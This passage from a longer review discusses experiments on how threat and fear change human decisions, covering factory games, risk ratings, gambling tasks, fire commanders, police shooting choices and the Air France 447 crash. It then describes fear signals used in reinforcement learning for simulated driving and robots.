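Threat also affected when people judged evidence strong enough to make a decision, in an experiment that used no shocks. Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, analysed the answers of 83 people who played a game. Participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then said whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. In the television factory 60% of the items were televisions, and in the telephone factory 60% were telephones.

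Each participant lost points on every visit to one factory and gained points on every visit to the other, whatever they answered. Separately, they gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, so they had a reason to be accurate in both factories.

Before the game, 40 of the participants were told that they would later have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, who would also record it on video. They never gave the speech, but they saw the room where the panel would sit and had 30 seconds to attempt six difficult maths problems. The other 43 expected to write a short essay that nobody would judge and got easy problems. Reported anxiety rose by 41% among those expecting the speech and fell by 6% among the others.

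Participants in the calm group leaned towards good news. They correctly identified the good factory 80% of the time but the bad one only 72%. The threatened group correctly identified the good factory 76% of the time and the bad one 77%, so threat removed the optimism without changing overall accuracy.

These percentages can go into the formulas for sensitivity and the criterion if the bad factory counts as danger. The results are approximate, because they use group averages and because participants chose how much evidence to see, but they make the two experiments easier to compare:

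| | de Voogd and colleagues | Globig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Possible electric shock | Speech in front of judges |
| Sensitivity (d′), calm | 1.55 | about 1.42 |
| Sensitivity (d′), threatened | 1.66 | about 1.45 |
| Criterion (c), calm | about 0.39 | about 0.13 |
| Criterion (c), threatened | about 0.35 | about −0.02 |

In the factory game, threat changed almost only the criterion. Threatened participants accepted the bad conclusion when the mix of items gave weaker evidence for it, but they did not look at fewer items before deciding.

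Globig and colleagues asked how threat had lowered the evidence needed. They used a drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a running total of evidence that moves between two limits, one for each answer. Threat could shift the starting point of the total, so that a person leans towards the bad answer before seeing any evidence, or it could make the total move faster towards the bad answer as evidence arrives. The second explanation fitted better. In the calm group, the total moved at a rate of 0.63 in the good factory and 0.46 in the bad one. In the threatened group, the rates were 0.55 and 0.63, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The starting points were almost the same in both groups.

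The change happened to be useful here because both factories were equally likely, so a neutral criterion was about right, and threat moved people towards it. But the speech had nothing to do with televisions or telephones. The same shift would have given someone who started out neutral a pessimistic bias, and Globig and colleagues warn that such a shift could harm people who see threats where there are none.

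The two experiments are compatible because only one made an answer unwelcome. Saying "stripes" did not affect the shock, whereas saying "bad factory" meant accepting a loss. One group also had a single glimpse of the evidence, while the other watched a sequence over several seconds. Neither experiment covers the driver's situation, in which the danger itself must be detected and there is little time. In that situation, threat might raise sensitivity, lower the criterion, or both.

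### Judging risks and benefits in a hurry

Time pressure can change people's judgements even when nothing threatens them. If people use the affect heuristic, they should rate a technology's benefits high and its risks low when they like it, and do the opposite when they dislike it. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, because people ban or abandon things that are dangerous and useless.

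In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on such feelings. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen and a beep if they were late. The rest could take as long as they wanted.

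For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across participants. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and the correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 without a time limit to −0.71 with one. The evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated the correlation across items for each participant. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

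The time pressure was mild, with the hurried students taking about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5. The experiment also did not measure feelings, so it provides no direct evidence that the students were using them. Another explanation is that people decide whether something is good or bad overall and give that answer to both questions.

A second experiment tested this by giving students at the University of Oregon information about only the risks or only the benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. This fits the affect heuristic, but across all the texts, the information moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half of the time. When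 it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

The experiments show how a quick judgement can merge two questions into one, but not how often the merged answer is wrong, because neither experiment checked the ratings against actual risks. In an emergency, this merging could matter a great deal, because a dangerous action may also be the most useful one available.

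### Choosing between simple gambles

Fear might make people avoid gambles, exaggerate losses or grab immediate rewards. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, tested whether the threat of shock altered two well-known biases. The first is framing. People given £50 are more willing to gamble if the safe option is "lose £30" than if it is "keep £20", though both leave them with £20. The second is temporal discounting, the tendency to value a reward less if it comes later.

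The threat of a shock raised participants' anxiety ratings from about 2 out of 10 to about 6, but hardly changed their choices. The 83 people in the framing task gambled on 54% of trials when the safe option was worded as a loss and 37% when it was worded as a gain, and threat did not alter this gap. A statistical comparison favoured a model in which threat had no effect on framing by 7.6 to 1. Among 36 people who chose between smaller immediate sums and larger later ones, threat did not alter how much they discounted the later sums.

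In *Anxiety promotes memory for mood-congruent faces but does not alter loss aversion* (2016), Charpentier, Hindocha and colleagues reached a similar result with 55 people and a different task. Participants accepted or rejected 50/50 gambles between a gain and a loss. On average, they weighed losses about twice as heavily as gains. The evidence favoured no effect of threat by about 9 to 1, both for how often people gambled and for how heavily they weighed losses.

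Threat did affect participants' memory and how fast they decided. They had to remember where faces had appeared while they considered each gamble. In generally anxious people, threat improved memory for the location of fearful faces but worsened it for neutral faces. Charpentier and colleagues also found that participants decided about gambles faster under threat. In the framing task, people chose faster under threat only when the safe option was worded as a gain.

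Threat does not speed up every response. In the stripe-detection task, people answered about 16 milliseconds more slowly under threat, although the enforced wait makes that difference hard to interpret. The safest reading is that threat can change people's attention and pace without changing their preferences.

### Learning which choices are costly

In many real decisions, unlike in simple gambles, people have to discover the odds for themselves, and Antonio Damasio has argued that feelings help them do so. He explained the frontal-lobe patients' losses in the card game, and their missing skin responses, with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). As Finucane and colleagues summarise it, experience links mental images of outcomes to good or bad feelings, which are tied to states of the body. When someone considers an option with a negative marker, the feeling acts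 as an alarm. Damasio proposed that such markers make decisions faster and more accurate.

The card game, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task, has four decks. Two pay twice as much per card as the others but lose more over time, and players start out knowing nothing about the decks. Within each pair, one deck has frequent small losses and the other has rare large ones. The usual score is the number of cards taken from the good decks minus the number from the bad ones, and healthy players typically improve after about 40 cards.

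Damasio's group reported that before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to choose from them. This suggested that a bodily reaction can guide people before conscious knowledge does. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland argued that the original questions had been too broad to reveal what players knew. They repeated the game with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. Conscious knowledge might therefore have caused both the good choices and the sweating.

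Damasio's group replied that the hypothesis does not require the markers to work unconsciously or alone, and that emotional signals could support a decision even when the player knows the facts. They also pointed out that some of the patients could say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. This is good evidence that knowing about a danger is not always enough to make someone avoid it. It is weaker evidence that the feeling comes before the knowledge, which is what matters most for a quick alarm.

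Fear of the surroundings might interfere with learning even if feelings about an option help it. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024) rebuilt the card game in virtual reality. Players passed through 100 rooms, each with four doors in place of the decks, and each door moved them closer to the exit or further from it. Half of the 100 participants had to escape from a collapsing building. They began by riding a lift past fire and exploding lights as it filled with smoke. The other half rode past ordinary offices and were only told to leave the building.

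Players in the collapsing building scored −13.04 on average, compared with −0.92 for those in the ordinary one. This means they chose one of the two better doors about 43.5% of the time instead of 49.5%. The calm players were choosing significantly better by the second block of 20 rooms, but the threatened players didn't do so until the fourth. Both groups spent about the same time on each choice.

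In a model of the choices, the threatened players were no more sensitive to losses than the calm players, but they reacted more strongly to rewards and switched doors more often. Laycock and colleagues suggest that the switching was impulsive, since it did not lead to better choices. The result for losses is surprising, because a simple fear signal might be expected to make an animal or a machine give more weight to losses.

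Laycock and colleagues designed the game so that the fear was integral to the choice, because a good door took the player further from the danger. In the shock experiments on framing and loss aversion, no choice of gamble could prevent a shock. This difference might explain why threat changed choices in the game but not in the shock experiments, but the game experiment did not compare the two kinds of fear directly. The threatening rooms were also darker and noisier than the calm ones, so distraction may have caused some of the harm. The statistical evidence for the overall difference in scores was modest (p = 0.034).

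### Fear and willingness to take risks

A 2020 meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 68 samples totalling about 9,500 people and found a small to moderate link between fear and taking fewer risks. The average correlation was 0.22, but results varied widely between studies. The analysis included people with anxiety disorders and studies that measured natural differences in anxiety, so the average does not show how a sudden fright affects a typical person.

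*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) also describes experiments with conflicting results. In one, financial professionals became more averse to risk after researchers made them fearful or worried. Another linked fearfulness to more risk taking.

The largest experiment, *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), used film clips to make people feel calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted. A control group saw no clips. The 7,000 participants made choices with real money at stake, and the researchers had published a detailed analysis plan in advance. The clips strongly changed the intended emotions, but risk taking did not differ significantly between the positive and negative clips, or between the clips and the control group. This is strong evidence against a substantial effect of incidental emotion in that setting, but it does not rule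 out an effect of fear that comes from the choice itself.

Smaller studies have found effects that depend on who is choosing or how they think about the situation. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions from one task influenced later decisions about risk, but only in men. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* found that the link between people's general fearfulness and their risk taking changed direction depending on how far they mentally distanced themselves from events. It found no main effect of induced emotions on risk preference. *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking* reports no clear evidence that incidental fear reduced risk taking, though its title describes an increase after the fear had passed.

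Fear may influence how people estimate risks more than whether they take them. An influential theory holds that fear makes people pessimistic because it comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger makes them optimistic because it comes with a sense of certainty and control. *Associations of fear, anger, happiness and hope with risk judgments* (2025) repeated three of the original experiments with 780 people, measuring how prone they were to each emotion. The results supported the theory for optimism about risks in general, but not for preferences between risky options or for optimism about negative events, the kind an alarm is supposed to detect.

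The same frightening place can make people more cautious in one task and bolder in another. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2023), in *Effect of real-world fear on risky decision-making in medical school-based students*, tested 60 students on a glass platform 160 metres up a television tower, and again in a laboratory after a calming nature film. In one task, students earned money by inflating balloons that could burst at any moment. They pumped less on the tower, averaging 11.4 pumps compared with 13.0 in the laboratory. In the other task, students could see the odds before betting, and they bet about 50% of their points when they were on the tower, compared with 44% in the laboratory.

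The comparison shows that "fear reduces risk taking" is too simple, but it doesn't show which feature of the tasks made the difference. Fear may make people careful when the odds are unknown and bold when they are known. Excitement could also have raised the bets, since the students felt happier and more excited on the tower than in the laboratory.

### Which effects hold up

People in the gambling experiments reported much more anxiety under threat and still made the same choices, so weak threats don't explain the null results. Together with the 7,000-person experiment, these results are fairly firm evidence that fear from an unrelated source has little effect on simple choices about money. Several experiments also found that threat improves people's perception of coarse patterns, although the improvement is small.

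Threat lowered the standard of evidence for bad news and impaired learning in the virtual building, but each finding depends mainly on one experiment with about 100 people or fewer and needs replication. The speech in the factory game changed people's judgements even though it was unrelated to the task, so it isn't enough to ask whether a fear is integral or incidental. Threat's effects on speed and risk taking vary so much between tasks that results from one task don't reliably predict results in another.

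These experiments differ most from real emergencies in how much time they gave people. The stripe task imposed a four-second wait, the framing task allowed four seconds for each choice, and players in the factory game and the virtual building could take as long as they liked. A driver has perhaps a second to react to the pedestrian, and has had years of practice at noticing people near the road. Firefighters, police officers and pilots also make decisions in real danger, with little time and long experience.

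## Quick judgement among firefighters, police officers and pilots

Fast judgement works best outside the laboratory when people have faced many similar situations and learned how each one turned out. Experienced fire commanders make most of their decisions this way. Police officers may have to decide whether to shoot before they can be sure what a suspect is doing, and anxiety makes them more likely to shoot people who are surrendering. Airline pilots respond well to emergencies that unfold as rehearsed, but much less consistently when the same emergencies surprise them.

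### How fire commanders decide

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make urgent, life-or-death decisions. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described difficult incidents from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over each account to find decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They found 156 decision points in 32 incidents, and the officers had spent less than a minute on 122 of them (78%).

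The officers rarely felt that they had chosen anything, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works in it. They compared two or more options at only 18 points, and at the other 11 they had to invent a response.

In what Klein and colleagues call recognition-primed decision making, a fire commander takes in cues, such as the colour of the smoke and the construction of the building, and matches the scene to a type of fire known from experience. The match suggests what will happen next and a typical action. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action there. If it seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or rejects it and considers the next most typical action. The commander considers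 one option at a time, and so has a usable one from the start and never needs to rank a list.

In one incident, a semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a road sign below an overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and she was lying face down. The commander imagined turning her over, saw that this would endanger her and the crew, and rejected the harness. A rescue strap had the same drawback. The commander then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It can be buckled from behind, so the commander called for one. The decision took less than a minute.

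The belt was too big, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only later that a rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler. The method finds an action that looks good enough, and it can miss a better one that is no longer standard practice.

The 81% figure describes how the officers decided. The study did not score whether their decisions were right. The figure also relies on memory. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves, and nobody formally checked whether different researchers would classify the decisions the same way. As expected, recognition was less common when the situation was unfamiliar. It accounted for only 10 of 22 decision points at an oil pumping station fire that took almost a week to put out and was unlike anything the local crews had seen.

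### The "sixth sense"

Fear plays no part in Klein's model, and the study did not measure it. In the case closest to a feeling of alarm, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what appeared to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. The officer suddenly ordered everyone out without knowing why. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute.

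The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues offer a plainer explanation, that the combination of heat, noise and response to water did not fit an ordinary house fire. A mismatch like this prompted an officer to change plans in three of the 156 decisions.

The order to leave came before any explanation, which makes it a good human example of a quick learned alarm. Unease may have interrupted the officer's work, as Simon's theory of emotion would suggest, but the interviews cannot confirm this. The unease was useful only because the officer had learned what normal house fires are like. A beginner might have felt just as frightened in every burning building.

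*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a similar case, in which nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. Researchers then questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of these researchers and a new colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and created a course to teach new nurses the early signs. People can therefore sometimes turn an intuition into an explicit list of cues that others can check.

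### How much time a police officer has

In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) studied decisions made in much less time than a fire commander usually has, which is at least several seconds. They recruited 24 participants, nearly all serving police officers, at a conference for tactical units. Each participant pointed a training pistol at an armed "suspect" ten feet away and ordered the suspect to drop the gun. The suspects, mostly students, held pistols loaded with wax marking rounds. The researchers told four out of five suspects to shoot and the rest to surrender, so participants could not simply fire at the first movement.

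Heusler and Sutter (2022) report in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* that suspects who started with the gun pointing at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. The officers, who were already aiming, took 380 milliseconds to fire back. Even with this advantage, an officer who waited for the suspect to move would on average have fired slightly too late.

Police officers spend most of their reaction time deciding. Blair and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which officers fired when a light came on. They took 0.31 seconds, and only 0.08 of that was spent pulling the trigger. When they had to interpret several lights before deciding, they took 0.56 seconds. In that version, 9% of them fired when they should not have and 4% failed to fire when they should have.

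The argument for an oversensitive smoke detector does not justify officers shooting on weaker evidence. It depends on false alarms doing little harm, and here a false alarm may kill an innocent person. A better response is to look for an action that does little harm if the suspect poses no threat. Heusler and Sutter cite an experiment in which officers fired fewer mistaken shots when they held their guns lower, which kept the suspect's hands in view, and lost little time.

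### What anxiety does to the decision to shoot

*Shoot or Don't Shoot? Why Police Officers Are More Inclined to Shoot When They Are Anxious* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) reports a test of 36 officers in a calm condition and an anxious one, where they risked being shot at with training projectiles. The suspects either had a gun or surrendered. Anxious officers responded faster to armed suspects, but they also shot more often at surrendering suspects, and their aim was worse.

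Anxiety did not noticeably change where the officers looked. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected and less on what they saw. In signal detection terms, anxiety mainly lowered their criterion for shooting. The laboratory experiment with faint stripes found no such change. The police results are a better guide to emergencies because the officers were in a hurry and were judging the threat itself.

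Experience does not always protect against such mistakes. In *A Reasonable Officer*, 34 participants (27.9%) made at least one lethal-force error in a highly realistic scenario. Twenty-five had just shot the suspect when a bystander quickly pointed a phone at them, and they shot the bystander too, even though the bystander was saying aloud that it was a video recording. Fourteen shot the suspect earlier in the scenario, while the suspect held a knife and threatened only self-harm. Five made both errors.

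The odds that an officer shot the suspect who had the knife rose by 37% with each higher level of training and by 12% with each year of service. Training may have taught officers to treat a knife as a signal to shoot, but officers with more training may also have differed in other ways that explain the association.

Officers can also err by waiting too long to shoot. Heusler and Sutter report that Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat became an actual attack. They also cite a study in which military personnel became less likely to shoot an unarmed person after training that exposed them to stress. This suggests practice can change how people behave under threat, even if it does not remove their fear.

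### Race and the decision to shoot

Social stereotypes can also bias quick judgements of danger. In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) had students play a video game in which Black and White men held either guns or harmless objects such as phones. The players had to shoot the armed men and press a different button for the others. They were faster to shoot an armed man if he was Black and faster to spare an unarmed man if he was White. When the researchers shortened the time limit, players mistakenly shot more unarmed Black men than White men.

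The players were about equally good at telling guns from other objects whatever the man's race, but they needed less evidence to shoot a Black man. Mekawi and Bresin's 2015 meta-analysis of 42 studies also found a lower threshold for shooting Black targets, though the average effect was small.

Players might have a lower criterion because they lean towards shooting before they see any object, or because they interpret the object differently depending on who is holding it. Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2018), in *How Race Affects Evidence Accumulation During the Decision to Shoot*, used a drift-diffusion model to distinguish these explanations. They found that race, like threat in the factory game, changed how fast evidence built up, not the starting point. If they are right, telling people to begin with an open mind would not remove the bias, because it enters while they are looking at the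 object.

Researchers disagree about whether trained officers have the same bias. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll et al., 2007) compared police officers with members of the public. Both groups showed racial bias in how fast they responded. But the officers were better at telling armed men from unarmed ones, and unlike the public, they did not set a lower threshold for shooting Black men. Training seemed to keep the bias from affecting the final decision.

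James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, found a bias in the opposite direction. They tested 80 patrol officers with life-size video scenarios instead of photographs and buttons. The officers took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones and were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects. Officers may worry more about the consequences of shooting a Black person, or they may have been especially careful because researchers were watching.

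The button task may exaggerate a racial bias that officers can control when they have more to look at, and the video scenarios may fail to reveal a bias that appears on the street. Neither is enough to establish how race affects real shootings, which also depend on whom officers stop and what happens before anyone draws a gun.

### Training officers where to look

If anxious officers act on what they expect to see, teaching them where to look may help. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, found that correct decisions, both to shoot and to hold fire, were associated with efficient and precise visual attention. In one of the studies, elite officers who correctly shot an armed suspect directed 18% of their looks at the object in the suspect's hand early on and 71% later. This correlation does not show that looking at the hands improved their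 decisions.

Heusler and Sutter compared two kinds of firearms training for German police cadets, each lasting 90 minutes. Thirty-five cadets learned to watch a suspect's hands and hips, keep both eyes open and hold the gun low for longer. Another 25 had traditional training in speed and accuracy. Before and after the training, the cadets took a test with live ammunition, facing life-size videos of a man who drew either a pistol or something harmless, such as a passport or a wallet.

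After the gaze training, 12 of the 35 cadets went from wrongly holding fire to correctly shooting the armed man, and none got worse. In the traditional group, three of 25 improved and one got worse. The published counts also imply that the number who wrongly shot the unarmed man fell from 11 to three in the gaze group. If these cadets had only lowered their criterion for shooting, wrongful shots would have increased, so they had become better at telling the two cases apart. But wrongful shots fell about as much in the traditional group, perhaps because everyone had learned from the first test, so the gaze training had an advantage only in recognising guns.

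In *When failure is not an option*, Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024) turned the course into "blended" training, combining an 18-minute video with practical exercises. They randomly assigned 45 officers with an average of 13 years' service to this course or a traditional one, and used a gas-powered replica pistol. They repeated the experiment with 52 cadets in *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* (2024).

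| | Participants | Time to first shot, gaze training | Time to first shot, traditional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heusler and Sutter | 60 cadets | 1,083 → 820 ms | 780 → 743 ms |
| Olma and colleagues, officers | 45 officers | 969 → 551 ms | 948 → 931 ms |
| Olma and colleagues, cadets | 52 cadets | 1,115 → 824 ms | 1,012 → 1,159 ms |

The times run from when the gun became clearly visible to the first shot, and they exclude people who failed to shoot in either test. In all three experiments, the gaze group became significantly faster and the traditional group did not. The result is weakest in Heusler and Sutter's experiment, where the gaze group started much slower and so had more room to improve. The two later experiments started with more evenly matched groups and still found a clear benefit.

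Neither of the later experiments found a significant improvement in decisions, because there was little room to improve. Nobody shot an unarmed suspect before or after training, so the videos were too easy to show whether faster officers had become more willing to shoot. Two cadets fired before the gun was clearly visible, which counted as an error even though the suspect was armed. All three experiments tested people immediately after training, so they do not show how long the benefit lasts.

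### Startle and surprise in the cockpit

Pilots distinguish between startle and surprise. Startle is a reflex. A sudden bang makes people blink, tense up and briefly lose track of what they were doing. Surprise comes from finding that events do not match expectations. It can last much longer because it continues until the person works out what is happening.

The best-known case is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, which made the speed readings inconsistent. The autopilot then disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. The readings were wrong for only about a minute, and the pilots could have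 kept the aircraft safe by holding a suitable nose angle and engine thrust.

Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, the crew needed to push the nose down, but the pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

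The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the pilots' first actions and in their failure to understand the situation. It inferred this from the flight recorders, since nobody measured the pilots' reactions. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning stopped when the danger was greatest, because the measured speed had become so low that the aircraft's computers treated the data as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose briefly, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

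The pilots had practised stalls and unreliable speed readings, but not at high altitude. The BEA also criticised airline training in general because its exercises were repetitive and predictable.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies such as a stall, sometimes in the familiar form used in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses to unexpected emergencies were less appropriate and varied widely. Although they knew the right responses, they had partly learned to give them when a training exercise led them to expect the emergency. The experiment was too small to show how common serious errors would be in real flights.

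### Two conditions for trusting a quick judgement

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied experts with good intuition. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but they agreed that intuition is a form of recognition and that people can trust it only under two conditions.

The first condition is a regular environment, in which learnable cues reliably predict what happens next. A burning building meets this condition because it usually shows some sign before it collapses. The price of a single share does not, because any public information that could predict it would already have changed it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, the right bet often loses, but skilled players win more over time.

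The second condition is enough practice, with quick and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that chess masters need about 10,000 hours to acquire their skill and learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. The predictions kept coming true because the doctor did not wash between patients and was spreading the disease.

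Rare emergencies often follow regular patterns but give people too little chance to learn them. A stalled aircraft obeys the same physical laws every time, yet most airline pilots never experience a high-altitude stall outside a simulator. Fire commanders may have seen hundreds of house fires, but Kahneman and Klein point out that they lack the necessary experience for a skyscraper fire in which the structural supports have lost their heat shielding.

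Feedback is also poor when acting on the alarm prevents the predicted harm. A commander who evacuates a building that then stays standing may never learn whether it was about to collapse. An officer who shoots someone reaching into a jacket may learn too late that the person was unarmed, and most officers will never have a second case to compare it with.

People who lack this experience still come up with quick answers, and Kahneman and Klein found no feeling that reliably distinguishes a skilled intuition from a poor one. Confidence depends more on how consistent the evidence is than on how good it is. They recommend deciding whether to trust an intuition by looking at how regular the environment is and what chance the person has had to learn it. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, as long as trainees do not know which emergency is coming or whether there will be one.

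## Fear signals trained into driving systems and robots

Researchers have trained simulated cars and small robots with signals they call fear, and in published tests these machines crash less often than ones trained by standard methods. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the fear signal, because these designs also use expert demonstrations, heavy penalties for crashing or fixed limits on steering and braking. The clearest evidence that a separate fear system can help comes from much simpler simulations, in which researchers varied the strength of the fear and kept the task the same.

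Nearly all of these systems use reinforcement learning, which gives a machine the repeated practice and quick feedback that people need to develop good intuition. A driving agent might gain a little reward for each metre of progress and lose a lot in a collision. It has to make some mistakes before it can learn to avoid them, so most training takes place in simulators.

### Penalty, limit or switch

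A fear signal is a number that rises with predicted harm or uncertainty. One way to use it is as a penalty during learning. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, write the agent's goal in this case as

expected reward − λ × risk

where λ sets how much reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of risk. The penalty changes which habits the agent acquires. Engineers can remove the fear signal after training, and the habits remain.

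Designers can also set a limit on fear, and the agent then seeks as much reward as it can while keeping its average fear below that limit. During training, the software raises λ when average fear is above the limit and lowers it when average fear is below. A limit on the average still permits brief extremes. If the limit is 0.1, a drive with 95 seconds at a fear of 0.05 and five seconds at the maximum of 1 is allowed, because its average is just under 0.1. Mahajan and Seymour describe a stricter alternative, conditional value at risk, which scores an agent only on its worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It takes more computing because the agent has to estimate the whole range of outcomes.

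The signal can be used as a switch that transfers control to something else when the signal crosses a threshold. The signal must work while the machine is driving, so this use is the most similar to the quick alarm in the truck example.

### Intrinsic fear and FNI-RL

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) uses fear as a penalty to keep a neural network from forgetting the dangers it has learned to avoid. A network that learns from recent experience stops seeing crashes once it drives well, so it gradually forgets what it learned about them and starts driving dangerously again. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

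Their solution was a second network, the fear model, which learns from a permanent store of dangerous situations as well as from safe ones. It estimates the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. When the main network updates its estimate of an action's value, it aims for

reward + value of the best next action − λF

The fear is "intrinsic" because the agent generates it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, a 2025 paper on the same idea, likewise defines intrinsic rewards as those that come from the agent's internal model rather than its environment.

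In one test, the agent earned more reward the higher it climbed a hill, but died if it went over the edge. A standard agent learned to stay back from the edge but later began walking off it again. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Showing the standard agent its past catastrophes more often did not help, so Lipton and colleagues concluded that the agent needed to learn about the danger zone around those catastrophes.

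The warning also had to come early enough. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a five-step warning kept failing because the fear model signaled danger only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues lengthened the warning to 20 steps. The more successful agents often had fear values between 0.1 and 0.5, which let them learn the difference between mild and certain danger.

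The fear signal did not always make the agents safer. They scored higher in the video games Asteroids and Seaquest, but while they lost fewer lives in Asteroids, they died about as often as before in Seaquest. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents had learned to trade lives for points.

They also proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by training with an accurate fear model. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best possible agent spends a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, the agent trained with the fear model loses at most λε per step on average. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. The guarantee is much weaker for tasks such as merging into fast traffic, where even an excellent driver spends time close to danger. If ε is 40%, with the same λ, the possible loss rises to 0.2.

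Fear-neuro-inspired reinforcement learning (FNI-RL) applied the idea to driving. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent seeks reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and an opposing agent disturbs it to try to increase that fear. The fear signal combines expected harm with uncertainty. NTU in Singapore, whose researchers helped develop FNI-RL, reports that it had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations, and that it avoided collisions better than human drivers when another vehicle suddenly cut in (NTU, 2024).

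### How SAGE decides to hand over control

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, a system that uses a fear signal as a penalty, a limit and a switch. SAGE is meant for a car that already drives fairly well and needs to learn about rare hazards. When the fear signal gets too high, an expert takes over, and the car learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a hand-written program or another trained network.

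SAGE has a world model, a group of neural networks that each predict what will happen if the car takes a particular action. From their predictions it calculates

F = βĉ + (1 − β)σ̂

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, such as a collision, and σ̂ is the uncertainty of the predictions, adjusted to a similar scale. β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each gets. SAGE can predict several steps ahead, so F can rise before a danger is immediate.

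The threshold for a handover changes with the situation:

τ = τmax − ρ(τmax − τmin)

The value ρ rises from 0 towards 1 as the world model's recent predictions get worse, which lowers the threshold in unfamiliar places. Hu and colleagues call the prediction error "curiosity", but it has the opposite effect of everyday curiosity, because it makes the car more likely to give up control. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, by Hu, Mo and colleagues, also pairs fear with curiosity in an earlier robot navigation model.

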